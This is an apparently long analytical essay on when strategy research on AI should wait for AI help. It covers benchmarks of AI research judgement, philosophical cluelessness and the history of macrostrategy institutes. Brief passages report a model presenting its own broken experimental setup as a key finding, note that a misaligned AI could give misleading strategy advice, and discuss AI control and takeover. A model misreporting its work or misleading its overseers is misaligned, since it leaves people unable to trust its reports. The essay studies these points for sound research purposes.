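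- Exploring what people can influence now, especially the order in which they automate different kinds of work.
- Clarifying basic concepts, such as what sort of thing an AI system is.

The last cluster resembles Flynn's disentanglement research. The Forethought researchers include it because AI may learn to do strategy research within existing concepts before it can devise better ones, and good concepts would then improve much of the later work. A commenter doubted it was worth doing because conceptual work seemed the slowest and the hardest to evaluate.

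The researchers would leave parts of several well-known topics for later:

| Topic | Leave for later | Study now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent AI | Rules for weaker systems that could lead on to later ones |
| Alignment | How to align or govern superintelligence | Risks from early systems |
| Coups | Those that only very strong AI makes possible | Nearer-term concentration of power |
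| Space | How to share out galaxies | A little scoping work |
| Deals with AI systems | What goals would make a misaligned AI accept a deal | Whether AI systems able to make deals will appear early |
| AI welfare | How companies should respond to AI systems' various reports about themselves | Which early decisions might be hard to undo |
| Acausal trade (cooperation between agents who can't communicate but can reason about each other) | Most detailed arguments | Whether it could matter early |

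For these later-stage topics, they would assume a question can wait unless someone gives a reason it can't. But they would often still work out a quick first answer, in case they have misjudged what can wait.

They think current understanding of strategy for the early period is shallow, and that people are wrong to treat it as settled, with only implementation left. Forecasters can predict single quantities reasonably well, but that doesn't tell anyone where to intervene when many developments affect one another. They disagree with campaigners like Green-Lowe, who thinks the field already has good policies, although they accept that some people should concentrate on implementation.

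Muehlhauser's question about tighter regulation can't wait either, because governments are arguing about it now. But its answer may depend on events long after the early period. The Forethought researchers doubt that anyone can reason backwards reliably from such a distant and different future, so they would look ahead only until the world economy has grown, say, a hundredfold. That makes the question more manageable, but a consideration from beyond that point could still reverse the answer, as in Bostrom's ladders.

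Waiting for better AI also makes more sense for thinking than for building. One commenter pointed out that some preparations, such as monitoring for new diseases, involve delays that later thinking cannot remove. Strategists therefore need to identify those preparations early, even if they leave much else until later.

### How much less is the work worth?

Another commenter on the EA Forum thought the argument was sound if people could be sure which topics would later receive over a hundred times as much work. But they can't be sure, because the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, might happen inside a company that doesn't do this research. AI might also improve more slowly at the kind of thinking required, or the answer might be needed sooner than expected.

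Let p be the probability that later AI does 100 times as much work on a topic, and suppose that otherwise it does nothing. If that much work cuts the value of today's contribution to a hundredth, the expected value of working on the topic now, as a share of what it would be without AI, is:

(1 − p) + p/100

At p = 50%, a topic keeps about half its value, and at 90% it keeps about 11%. Halving a topic's value often won't change what a person should work on, because their best topic can easily be more than twice as valuable as the next best. A chance that AI will do the work is therefore a reason to value a topic less, but seldom enough to rule it out.

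The commenter then asked how a whole field should divide its effort, assuming logarithmic returns, under which the value of an extra hour is inversely proportional to the hours already spent. Suppose two topics matter equally, but AI may take over one of them, with probability p. The field does best when an extra hour is worth the same on both, so the topic AI may take over should get (1 − p) times as much work as the other. That is half as much at 50% and a tenth as much at 90%. With 30 researchers, the split would be 20 and 10 in the first case and about 27 and 3 in the second.

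Late topics often have higher stakes, which can offset the whole discount. If a late topic matters ten times as much as an early one, it deserves as many researchers even at p = 90%.

The commenter worried that it was unrealistic to assume either overwhelming help or none. Suppose instead that no help, ten times as much work and a hundred times as much are equally likely. With logarithmic returns, today's work keeps 1, 1/11 and 1/101 of its value in the three cases, an average of about 37%. Nearly all of that average comes from the case with no help, so the chance of getting little or no help matters much more than how much help there would otherwise be.

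One of the Forethought researchers agreed with the mathematics but would use it differently. Someone who works on a late topic is betting that AI help won't arrive in time, so she should plan the project for worlds where it doesn't and ask how much influence she would have there. At a 50% chance of timely help, the discount disappears if her work would count twice as much without that help, and only a quarter of the value remains if it would count half as much. The researcher didn't know which was more likely. Worlds without timely help look worse, but people might do more good by making that help more likely.

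They also disagreed about how high p can reasonably be. The commenter thought it hard to reach 90% for many topics, partly because outsiders might lack access to the best AI tools and partly because new ideas take time to spread. The Forethought researcher thought more than 90% was reasonable for some topics, arguing that people living before the Industrial Revolution could have predicted that humanity would have much more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone reached the Moon. The researcher admitted treating timely help as the default, but would bet only part of the field's effort on it.

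Another commenter wondered why, on this view, Forethought should do strategy research at all instead of trying as hard as possible to make the handover to AI go well. One possible reason, the commenter suggested, is that doing some of the work teaches people what good work looks like, just as it is easier to hire for a job you know how to do.

### Waiting for an answer before acting

Leaving a question for AI is different from postponing an action until AI has answered it. In the earlier grant example, the grant is worth 20 units if the funder makes it now, and 23.4 if people study it first and lose a tenth of the value by doing so. If AI could eventually determine for certain whether the grant would do harm, waiting for the answer would be worth 40 × (1 − d) units, where d is the share of the value lost by waiting. Waiting is better than the human study only if d is less than about two fifths.

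A five-year wait could easily lose more than that. If transformative AI arrives soon after AI becomes good at strategy, the wait would use up nearly all the time in which the grant could matter. The funder would have to decide using human research or no research at all. This is why the Forethought researchers give early decisions priority.

### How good AI is at research judgement

The view depends on AI becoming good at strategy before the later decisions have to be made. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested a related skill they call experimental research taste. They gave 20 AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI coding agent, the same in every run, did the programming. Each run had up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip. At least two human experts attempted each problem under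 the same conditions, and the best human attempt set the standard.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But when Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and compared only final scores, they found a doubling every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Strategy researchers need better answers more than they need to save computing time, so the slower rate is probably the closer guide. A hundredfold improvement would take about 20 months at the faster rate and about eight years at the slower one. Neither rate measures strategy capacity, but both times fall within Forethought's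 range of 1.5 to 15 years, so even a good benchmark does little to narrow it.

Strategy research also lacks the clear score that these problems provided. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts could see their scores. The results still suggest that AI loses some of its advantage without feedback on how well it is doing, which nobody could give in most strategy research.

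Jaffe and Sherburn did not test whether models can choose problems worth solving. They did classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality, and none had a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions had one either, so this isn't evidence that people are more original.

The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest human researchers first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

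Epoch AI found similar faults in work closer to a strategist's. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models did better at clearly defined tasks than at open-ended ones. They could suggest promising research directions, for example, but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

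In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An Epoch researcher could spot that by looking at the setup, but a mistaken assumption in a paper on how China would respond to American regulation might go unnoticed for years.

Newer models did not change the verdict. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that six models tried Epoch's own work in November, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Epoch also tested whether AI can automate AI research and development, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen 2026) concludes from early results that it cannot yet.

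These results are more of a problem for anyone who would hand strategy to AI now than for Forethought, whose view allows several years for AI to improve. Someone who expects the marker in five years can accept all of them.

### Which skills arrive first

AI could become very good at AI research while remaining mediocre at strategy. Jaffe and Sherburn put their faster growth rate into an existing forecasting model, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, though they call this a naive extrapolation. If something like this happened, the time left for strategy could shrink before AI became much help with it.

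Ajeya Cotra, a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours that AI helped her friends in machine learning much more than it helped her with unusual thinking and decisions about grants. She thinks this gap will grow as work gets further from programming and machine learning, so AI may not be very good at moral philosophy, negotiation or policy design by default. AI learns fastest when success can be recognised quickly. Readers can quickly tell whether a policy paper looks sensible, but training a model on their approval could teach it to write papers that look sensible whether or not they are right.

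Cotra is still fairly optimistic about using AI on these problems. Once AI is good at AI research, people could use it to supply the missing skills. But the plan depends on a period of perhaps six months to a year when AI is already very useful but not yet uncontrollable, and she hopes for a pause to lengthen it. People would also need to know that the AI wasn't misleading them, since a misaligned system would have reason to give bad advice on strategy as well as on alignment.

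She advises people to specialise now in whatever will be hardest for AI, including slow physical work such as stockpiling protective equipment. Funders' spending might change too. More than 80% of her organisation's grant money pays salaries, and within a few years most of it might buy AI labour instead.

*6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* is more hopeful about AI's prospects in strategy itself. Its author, who builds tools for analysing decisions, thinks that trusted commentators rely mainly on public information and careful analysis, which AI could copy. The essay acknowledges that strategy is harder to check than mathematics, but suggests testing it through methods such as forecasting and strategy games. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat one such game, *Slay the Spire*, to winning over 90% of runs at its basic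 difficulty. However, a game has fixed rules and a clear win or loss, and a player can start again.

Even good answers may take time to have an effect. The same essay guesses that if transformative AI were five years away, it might take three of those years for AI strategists to become capable and trusted. It also suggests that bad decisions often come from conflicts of interest or stubbornness, when someone has already recommended the right course and been ignored. In the earlier grant example, a study was worth a delay that lost a tenth of the value only if the funder followed its advice more than about 37% of the time. A hundred times as much research wouldn't by itself make the funder follow the advice more often.

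In their tests, neither Epoch nor Jaffe and Sherburn asked a model whether a policy would do more good than harm. A commenter on the essay proposes a more direct test, in which an AI system or a person recommends a strategy today and the most trusted AI available in ten years grades it. The grader would have to judge AI and human recommendations fairly.

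## The view that research cannot settle the sign

A grader ten years from now would know which recommendations people had followed and what happened next, but might still not know whether the results were good on the whole, because most of the consequences would still be to come. Philosophers call the general problem cluelessness. Some of them think it affects anyone who judges actions by all their consequences. If they are right, even a great deal of strategy research could leave the sign of an AI policy as uncertain as before.

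### Crossing the road and saving a child

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves separated two problems that earlier writers had run together. In an example of the first, simple cluelessness, someone stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays both of them by a few seconds, which changes whom they meet, when some couples conceive and therefore which children they have. What those children do will probably matter far more than the crossing, and nobody can foresee it. Greaves thinks this shouldn't trouble the helper. For every story in which helping leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does, so these effects cancel out in expected value, though the actual effects won't.

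Complex cluelessness arises when there are reasons to think one option's distant effects would tend to be much better, different reasons to think the same of the other option, and no clear way to weigh them. Hilary Greaves's example is malaria nets. Saving children affects the size of later generations, perhaps increasing it because the children grow up and have families, perhaps reducing it because parents have fewer children when they expect them to survive. There are also serious arguments on both sides about whether a larger population would be good. These reasons aren't symmetrical, so nothing justifies assuming they cancel out.

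Muehlhauser's question about regulation has the same structure. Regulation could make American companies more careful, but it could also give an advantage to less careful foreign ones. These are different kinds of effect, and there is no reason to expect them to balance. Even the simple cases may be harder than Greaves believes, because *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails.

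Greaves did not propose research as a remedy in 2016, but she discussed the idea in a 2020 talk to students. GiveWell's 2012 analysis of malaria nets counted little more than the deaths of young children that the nets prevented. By 2020 the analysis also covered non-fatal illness, stillbirths and the spread of insecticide resistance in mosquitoes. Greaves praised this work but thought it had only slightly shifted the boundary between what people know and what they are clueless about, because it still left out the nets' effects on population over many generations.

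She doubts that adding detail to an ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis will help, but she still ended by calling for much more research. She was tentatively hopeful that people would be less clueless about actions aimed directly at the far future, such as preventing human extinction, than about bed nets.

### When a range replaces a number

Andreas Mogensen drew a more sceptical conclusion in *Maximal cluelessness* (2019). He assumed that someone in this position should have imprecise credences, represented by a range of probabilities, and considered a decision rule called maximality. Under this rule, she should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability in the range. If each option does better on some of them, she may choose either.

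Suppose that the funder in the earlier grant example still sees a 40% chance of 100 units of good but can say only that the chance of 100 units of harm is between 20% and 50%. The grant's expected value then ranges from 20 units to −10, and maximality permits the funder to make the grant or refuse it. A good study could show that the chance of harm is at most 45% and still give the funder no more guidance, because the expected value could still be as low as −5. To show that the grant is worth making, a study would have to bring the top of the range below 40%.

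The choice between studying and acting can be just as indefinite. In the same example, studying first was better than acting at once if the researchers caught half of the harmful grants, but slightly worse if they caught 30%. If a funder can't say where the researchers' success rate lies between those figures, the funder may choose either.

Mogensen compares the Against Malaria Foundation with Make-A-Wish, which spends about $7,500 on average to give a seriously ill child a special experience. GiveWell estimated in 2018 that, for $757 to $3,197, the malaria charity could do as much good as saving a young child's life. Mogensen argues that someone who cares only about the total good, and follows maximality, still needn't prefer the malaria charity. Each donation might slightly raise or lower the chance of human extinction, and even a tiny change could outweigh the lives saved.

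He was no more confident about work aimed at the far future, including efforts to warn people about AI. He argued that there was no good evidence that such work achieves its ultimate aims, and that none was "in the offing", because the effects unfold over periods too long to observe. Of the philosophers discussed here, he comes closest to saying that the usual kind of research can't settle the sign. He did ask for further study, but of how his decision rule applies to such projects.

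He can't prove that the ranges should be wide enough for his conclusion, and he admitted relying largely on intuition. He was even inclined to believe that effective altruists' usual priorities are right, but didn't know how to defend them without understating the uncertainty. The point about observation is also weaker for someone who mainly wants to avoid a catastrophe in the next few decades. Whether Chinese developers slow down when American ones do would matter a lot to that person, and the answer could become clear within a few years.

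### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Mogensen's ranges apply to possibilities that people can describe. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) argues that possibilities nobody has thought of make the problem worse. He credits Jesse Clifton with several of the main points.

The possibilities researchers think of depend on their interests, whom they talk to and perhaps a wish to find something worth doing, so they are not a random sample. Someone who notices a new objection to a policy should probably change her view of what else she has missed, but it is unclear by how much, because the considerations she already had could be biased for the policy or against it.

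The other difficulty is that even the possibilities people have thought of are very broad. "Misaligned AI takes over" covers an AI that leaves people nothing and one that leaves them 1% of the reachable universe. Researchers can split such categories into finer ones, but the number of categories grows exponentially with the number of features they consider. Each category also still contains outcomes of very different value.

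DiGiovanni applies this to AI control, which means preventing AI systems from doing serious harm even if they have harmful aims. In the example, a person's work on control could do anything from lowering the chance that AI permanently displaces people by two percentage points to raising it by one. It could raise the chance if the research sped up AI or made companies complacent. DiGiovanni says these figures are invented and argues that nobody has grounds for a narrower range.

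Another of DiGiovanni's examples shows that the sign can stay open even when people know exactly how an action changes the odds. Suppose a project moves ten percentage points of probability from a takeover by AI to rule by benevolent people, and one point from the takeover to rule by malevolent people. If B, R and M are the values of benevolent rule, the AI takeover and malevolent rule, the project's effect is:

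0.10 × (B − R) − 0.01 × (R − M)

If B is 1 and R is 0, the project is worth 0.05 when M is −5 and −0.10 when M is −20. More research on the odds wouldn't help, because the disagreement is about how bad malevolent rule would be compared with rule by AI.

People often deal with uncertainty about the far future by choosing a disaster, studying its causes thoroughly and supporting whatever seems likely to prevent it. DiGiovanni thinks this isn't robust, because people may have overlooked effects of both the disaster and the remedy. Later in the same series, DiGiovanni applies the same doubt to research itself. Research could lead to better choices, but it could also draw attention to a strategy that turns out worse than what the researcher would otherwise have done. Since nobody can weigh these possibilities against each other, DiGiovanni suspends judgment on whether research does more good than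 harm.

DiGiovanni still wants people to rethink the foundations of how they set priorities, and also suggests testing forecasting methods in fields where new considerations have often overturned conclusions, to see which hold up. DiGiovanni can't justify this work by saying it will improve the world on balance, and so relies partly on other values, such as being honest about why one acts.

Clifton has explored a less paralysing rule, under which one acts on the effects one can weigh and sets aside the rest. This would favour helping people soon, and strategy research would be useful when it let people weigh an effect they couldn't weigh before. DiGiovanni objects that there are many ways to divide up an action's effects, and that which action the rule favours depends on the division.

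This view is not a reason to campaign instead of doing research. If nobody can tell whether a year of research does more good than harm, the same is true of a year of campaigning.

### Finding some of the considerations

A toy model can show why partial research might help little. It restates the earlier calculation about undiscovered considerations as a probability of being right, though none of these philosophers proposed it.

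Suppose that n considerations remain undiscovered, and that each independently has a probability r of reversing the verdict on a policy. The present verdict is right if the number of reversals is even, since two reversals cancel out. With none left it is certainly right. Adding one more consideration changes the probability of being right from p to p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r, which multiplies its distance from ½ by (1 − 2r). After n considerations the probability is:

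½ × [1 + (1 − 2r)ⁿ]

| Considerations left to find | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If r is 0.1, finding two of five considerations raises researchers' chance of being right from 0.66 to 0.76. If r is 0.3, the same work raises it by less than three percentage points. If r is 0.5, researchers improve their chance only if they find every consideration.

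The value of the gain at r = 0.1 depends on the funder's other options. With the earlier payoffs of one unit gained or lost, finding the two considerations raises the expected value from 0.33 to 0.51, which would justify a delay that loses up to 36% of the value. But if the funder has a safe alternative worth 0.6, it will choose that with or without the research.

Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful. Real considerations often make a policy look somewhat better or worse without reversing the verdict, and they aren't independent, since one fact about China could bear on several of them. A discovery can also raise the estimate of n. A funder who thinks three considerations remain believes its verdict has a 0.76 chance of being right. If researchers find one and convince the funder that five more remain, that figure drops to 0.66, even though the verdict has improved.

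In the model, the present verdict is also never worse than a coin toss as long as r is at most 0.5. DiGiovanni's point about biased discovery casts doubt on that limit. If people notice reasons to act before they notice reasons not to, the next consideration may be more likely than not to reverse a verdict in favour of acting. Someone who knew about the bias could correct for it, but DiGiovanni thinks we don't know its direction.

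### Evidence that makes beliefs vaguer

In the toy model, research at worst does nothing. But people with imprecise credences can end up less sure what to do after research, and they can know this in advance.

Suppose X is a fair coin and Y is a coin with an unknown bias, tossed independently. Let q be the probability that Y lands heads. A person's initial credence that X landed heads is 0.5. A reliable witness then tells her that the two coins landed the same way. The chance that both landed heads is q/2 and the chance that both landed tails is (1 − q)/2, so the chance of a match is 1/2 whatever q is. Given a match, the probability that X landed heads is therefore q/2 divided by 1/2, which is q.

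If she has no idea what q is and lets it range from 0 to 1, her credence in heads must now range from 0 to 1 as well. If the coins had differed, the probability would have been 1 − q, which covers the same range. Either report replaces her precise credence of 0.5 with the whole range from 0 to 1, an effect philosophers call dilation.

Strategy research could have a similar effect. Imagine a funder who gives tighter regulation a 50% chance of reducing risk and has no idea how likely Chinese developers are to follow an American slowdown. Researchers then establish that regulation reduces risk if, and only if, those developers would slow down too. If the funder had treated the two questions as independent, its view of regulation would now be as vague as its view of how Chinese developers would respond. In practice, most people who doubt regulation do so partly because of China, so their views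 are already linked and the effect would be less extreme. The finding is still useful to anyone who can then study Chinese developers.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, worked out how dilation affects a decision. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but how they are divided between the urns is unknown. A fair coin decides which urn a marble will come from. A bet on black wins 3 units or loses 1, so its expected value is 1. Someone offers to reveal for free which urn the coin chose. Because that urn might hold only black marbles or only white ones, learning this would make the expected value of the bet range from −1 to 3.

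A person who always picks the option with the best worst case will refuse the bet once she knows the urn, because its worst case is then −1 and refusing is worth 0. She can foresee this, so she values hearing the answer at 0 and staying ignorant at 1, and she would give up almost one unit to avoid hearing it.

Good's theorem guarantees that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision, but it does not apply here because she has no single probability with which to calculate expected value. Bradley and Steele compare her range of probabilities to a committee whose members each have a precise view. Each member would want the information if that member alone could decide how to use it. But the members disagree about which urn holds the black marbles, and each knows that the committee will settle the disagreement by looking at the worst case.

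Maximality does better. After learning about the urn, the person may bet or refuse, and the choices open to her include whatever each member of the committee would recommend. By Good's theorem, each member rates following its own recommendation at least as highly as deciding without the information. Bradley and Steele use this to prove that maximality always permits a person to accept free evidence. It also sometimes permits her to pay to avoid evidence, and they think no plausible rule for imprecise credences can prevent this.

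### Ways out

The simplest reply is to insist on precise credences. If the person with the coins settles on 0.5 for q, the witness's report leaves her credence in X at 0.5, and Good's theorem holds again. Greaves called this the sceptical response and allowed that it might be correct. But the number may be arbitrary. In her 2020 talk, she imagined two donors who make opposite guesses about whether a larger population is good. One spends a large part of a salary on increasing the population and the other on reducing it, and their donations cancel out.

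However, people with imprecise credences can also pass up a guaranteed gain. Suppose someone's credence in an event ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. One bet pays $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, and another bet has the opposite terms. Taking both guarantees $5, but maximality permits her to refuse each in turn. Mogensen discusses this case and considers it a drawback, but knows of no rule that is better all things considered. Someone following the best-worst-case rule would accept both bets, but she would have to act as if her most pessimistic estimate were true.

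*Trust the Evidence* (Molinari 2023) offers a different defence of research. It accepts that Good's theorem fails for people with imprecise credences, so evidence need not raise their expected value, but argues that they can still value evidence in the sense that they defer to their better-informed selves. On this view, the funder who becomes vaguer about regulation after the study should still trust its later opinion over its earlier one.

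Some people are tempted to wager that cluelessness is false and carry on, since nothing they do is better than anything else if it's true. DiGiovanni answers that options whose ranges overlap aren't equal, because any slight advantage would break a tie between equal options. Adding 5 units to a grant worth between −10 and 20 makes it worth between −5 and 25, and the funder still has no reason to prefer making it. The wager is more persuasive for someone who gives cluelessness only some probability, though she then has to decide how to compare the cases where it's true with those where it isn't.

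Greaves herself doubted how serious the problem is. Decisions about going to war, choosing a job or having children also involve serious reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, yet most people make them without feeling paralysed. She concluded that the discomfort about charity is either excessive or has another source. Her argument is less reassuring for AI policy, because people can often see how a job turns out and change course, which is harder to do with AI policy.

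The most useful reply for strategy researchers may be that successive considerations matter less and less. In the toy model, suppose the strongest undiscovered consideration has a 0.2 chance of reversing the verdict, the next 0.1, and so on, halving each time without end. The present verdict is then right with probability 0.70, and finding the first two considerations raises this to 0.91. The result depends on researchers finding the strongest considerations early, which DiGiovanni's argument about biased discovery gives reason to doubt.

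Researchers could partly test this view on a single policy question by recording each new argument, its date and how far it moved their estimates. Steadily smaller shifts would favour continued research, though they could also mean that the researchers had stopped looking in new places.

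## What macrostrategy groups found and what changed because of it

Nobody appears to have kept a record of that kind, but macrostrategy groups have published accounts of about twenty years of work. These can sometimes be used to trace a finding to someone who acted differently because of it. Most were written by the groups or their allies, and several are also fundraising appeals.

### Five groups, two of them gone

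Nick Bostrom started the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 with three years of funding from the IT entrepreneur James Martin. Much of this history comes from *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), an insider's account that Sandberg describes as neither complete nor unbiased. At first the institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They wrote a lot about the ethics of human enhancement, partly because a European Union grant paid for it. AI became the main subject after 2010, when one chapter of Bostrom's planned book on existential risk grew into *Superintelligence*. Just before the pandemic the institute had about 40 staff, and Open Philanthropy had given it two large grants, of £1.6 million and £13.3 million.

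Oxford's philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, so much of the second grant remained unspent. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed in April 2024. Its staff jokingly defined "the Oxford" as the effort of reading and writing 308 emails, the number it once took to get a small grant paid into their account. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, also describes the university's grievances. Some were petty, such as the faculty having to pay for an uncancelled SIM card. But a senior researcher who resigned in 2021 had told Bostrom that he was neglecting relations with the university, and Sandberg agrees that the institute invested too little in them.

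The university gave no specific reason for the closure, and its spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the institute had made an important contribution to an emerging field. Neither side blamed the research findings, so the closure is poor evidence about their quality.

The Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, lasted from 2018 to July 2025 and used philosophy, economics and psychology to study how to do the most good. Hilary Greaves and Andreas Mogensen worked there. It published a case for giving the far future overriding weight, but also papers challenging the value of reducing existential risk. It published its last research agenda in 2024 and gave no reason for shutting down in its closing notice. Open Philanthropy had supported it too, including with two grants worth £2.4 million for running costs.

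GovAI began in 2017 as a programme of the Future of Humanity Institute and left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's rules. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), GovAI had 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025 and spent $11.9 million that year, almost twice as much as the year before. Most of its research is on narrower questions than Bostrom's, such as how outsiders could check whether AI companies follow their own safety policies.

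The Center on Long-Term Risk works on futures that contain suffering on an enormous scale. It changed its leadership twice in 2025 and sought $400,000 to meet its target budget for 2026. Forethought, the newest of the five, is larger than the Future of Humanity Institute was in its early years. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) set out two possible budgets for 2026: $4.1 million for about 13 full-time staff, or $5.1 million for about 16.

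### The successes 80,000 Hours lists

80,000 Hours argues that macrostrategy has been influential. Its first example is AI welfare, the idea that AI systems might have interests that matter morally. It credits Carl Shulman and Bostrom, who were looking for neglected issues of enormous scale. Anthropic now has the subject on its agenda, and researchers at other large AI companies are considering whether AI could be conscious.

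It is harder to say how much of this would have happened without the macrostrategy groups. Philosophers had asked about robots' rights decades earlier, and chatbots that talk fluently about their feelings would probably have revived the question. The groups can still deserve credit for starting sooner, but if others would have reached the same point two years later, that credit is only for two years of extra work. Two years is a tenth of the remaining time if transformative AI is twenty years away, and half if it is four years away.

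The research did not settle what to do about AI welfare. In 2023 Patrick Butlin and colleagues, including people at the Future of Humanity Institute, assessed existing AI systems against leading scientific theories of consciousness, which gave companies a method for such assessments. But protecting AI systems might conflict with controlling them, and the Global Priorities Institute published a paper on ten challenges in reconciling the two. A company that takes AI welfare seriously must now also ask which measures would do harm.

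The second example is the interests of future generations. 80,000 Hours says that Will MacAskill and Toby Ord were the first to stress these when comparing global problems, but the idea is older. Bostrom published his argument about the vast number of possible future lives in 2003, two years before he had an institute, and Sandberg acknowledges that others had already considered how much human extinction would matter. MacAskill and Ord did more to turn the idea into a way of choosing careers and donations, and many people in effective altruism acted on it.

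In this case the research made it harder to tell whether an intervention does more good than harm. Greaves's doubts about malaria nets, for example, arise only when she counts the nets' effects on later generations. If future people matter as much as present ones, she was right to count those effects. But a funder who accepts the argument has more reason to act while being less sure which actions help.

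Wild animal welfare, the third example, owes less to macrostrategy groups. 80,000 Hours credits researchers such as Yew-Kwang Ng, an economist at Monash University, who wrote about it in the 1990s, before any of the five groups existed. This shows that big-picture thinking can start a field without a dedicated institute. The sign of many possible interventions is still unclear. For example, a vaccine that protects rabbits from disease might leave more of them to starve.

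Ord's work with the United Nations is the most concrete case, because a specific institution sought his help. After he published *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk, the Secretary-General's office invited him to advise it. He contributed to a major report that called for AI regulation, new international institutions to govern existential risks and a laboratory to monitor long-term issues. 80,000 Hours says only that these proposals were in keeping with many of his ideas. The report had many contributors and might have recommended the same things without him, and recommending new institutions is still some way from creating them.

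In the same year, Muehlhauser had found the sign of AI regulation unclear. Ord may well have been right to support regulation, but his access to the United Nations shows only that officials listened to him. Someone with a mistaken view of regulation could have had the same access.

### Principles for acting without knowing the sign

Other ideas associated with the Future of Humanity Institute are rules for people who can't tell whether an action will help. One is differential technological development, which Bostrom introduced in 2002, before the institute opened. It means trying to speed up technologies that reduce existential risk and delay those that increase it, rather than asking whether progress as a whole should go faster or slower.

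Forethought's *Donate* page gives a modern example. Forethought researchers argued for faster work on AI tools that improve people's reasoning and coordination, and the Future of Life Foundation drew on this argument in a call for fellowship applications. The foundation did act on the argument, but it could have offered the same fellowships under another description.

The principle is useful only if people can tell which technologies are protective. Jan Leike, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, later helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers steer its further training. Ough reports that every major language model now depends on it. The method makes models more likely to do what people want, but it also makes them more useful and easier to sell. Someone applying Bostrom's principle could reasonably classify it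 as protective or not, and would need to estimate both effects to know whether to fund it.

Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. If they judge the action separately, the one who most overestimates its benefits will go ahead.

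The risk of harmful publication rises quickly with the number of laboratories that can publish on their own. Suppose publishing a discovery would do harm, and each laboratory that holds it has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking publication safe. If each decides alone, the chance of publication is 10% with one laboratory, 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) with five, and 65% with ten. If the five instead agree to publish only when at least three are in favour, the chance falls to 0.9%.

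The vote helps laboratories act under sign uncertainty without anyone learning more about the discovery. It depends on the laboratories making separate mistakes, though. If all five rely on the same flawed paper, they will all be wrong together, and the chance of publication is 10% with or without a vote. Strategy researchers are few and read one another closely, so a vote among them may offer less protection than it would if their mistakes were separate.

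Sandberg says that colleagues helped other organisations with their policies on information hazards, which are true information that could do harm. One would expect the curse to have changed a decision there, but he doesn't name the organisations or say that any withheld something as a result, perhaps because naming the information would defeat the purpose.

The institute's work on openness in AI did not settle whether openness does more good than harm either. Bostrom's 2017 paper set out some of the main issues, including that sharing research and software might reduce disparities and let more people contribute, but might also spread dangerous capabilities. Sandberg still presented this as an open question in 2024, when it was already the subject of heated public debate. In 2017, Carrick Flynn had listed openness among the ordinary rules of thumb he no longer trusted, so the analysis may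 have made careful people less certain. The analysis gave them better reasons for their doubts, but there is no evidence that it led a company to release or withhold a particular model.

### When researchers came closer to an answer

Some of the institute's work answered questions rather than opening new subjects. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall used fossil evidence to put an upper limit on how often natural hazards would drive humans extinct. This gave them a strong case that man-made dangers are larger. A funder who had planned to spend mainly on natural hazards would therefore have reason to shift toward man-made ones, but the result doesn't show which actions against them would work.

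The institute's pandemic research came closer to settling whether an action helps or harms. Jan Brauner and colleagues estimated how well governments' measures against Covid-19 had worked, and Sandberg describes their paper in *Science* as one of the most widely referenced in the journal's history. They could do this because many governments had already tried such measures against the same disease and recorded the results, whereas no comparable evidence exists for transformative AI.

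Jeffrey Ding's 2018 report on China's AI capabilities dealt with facts that partly determine whether American regulation does more good than harm, though it had no outcomes to measure. According to Sandberg, it corrected several widespread misconceptions about US-China competition. Research like this can narrow a disagreement about policy, but Sandberg names nobody who changed a policy after reading the report.

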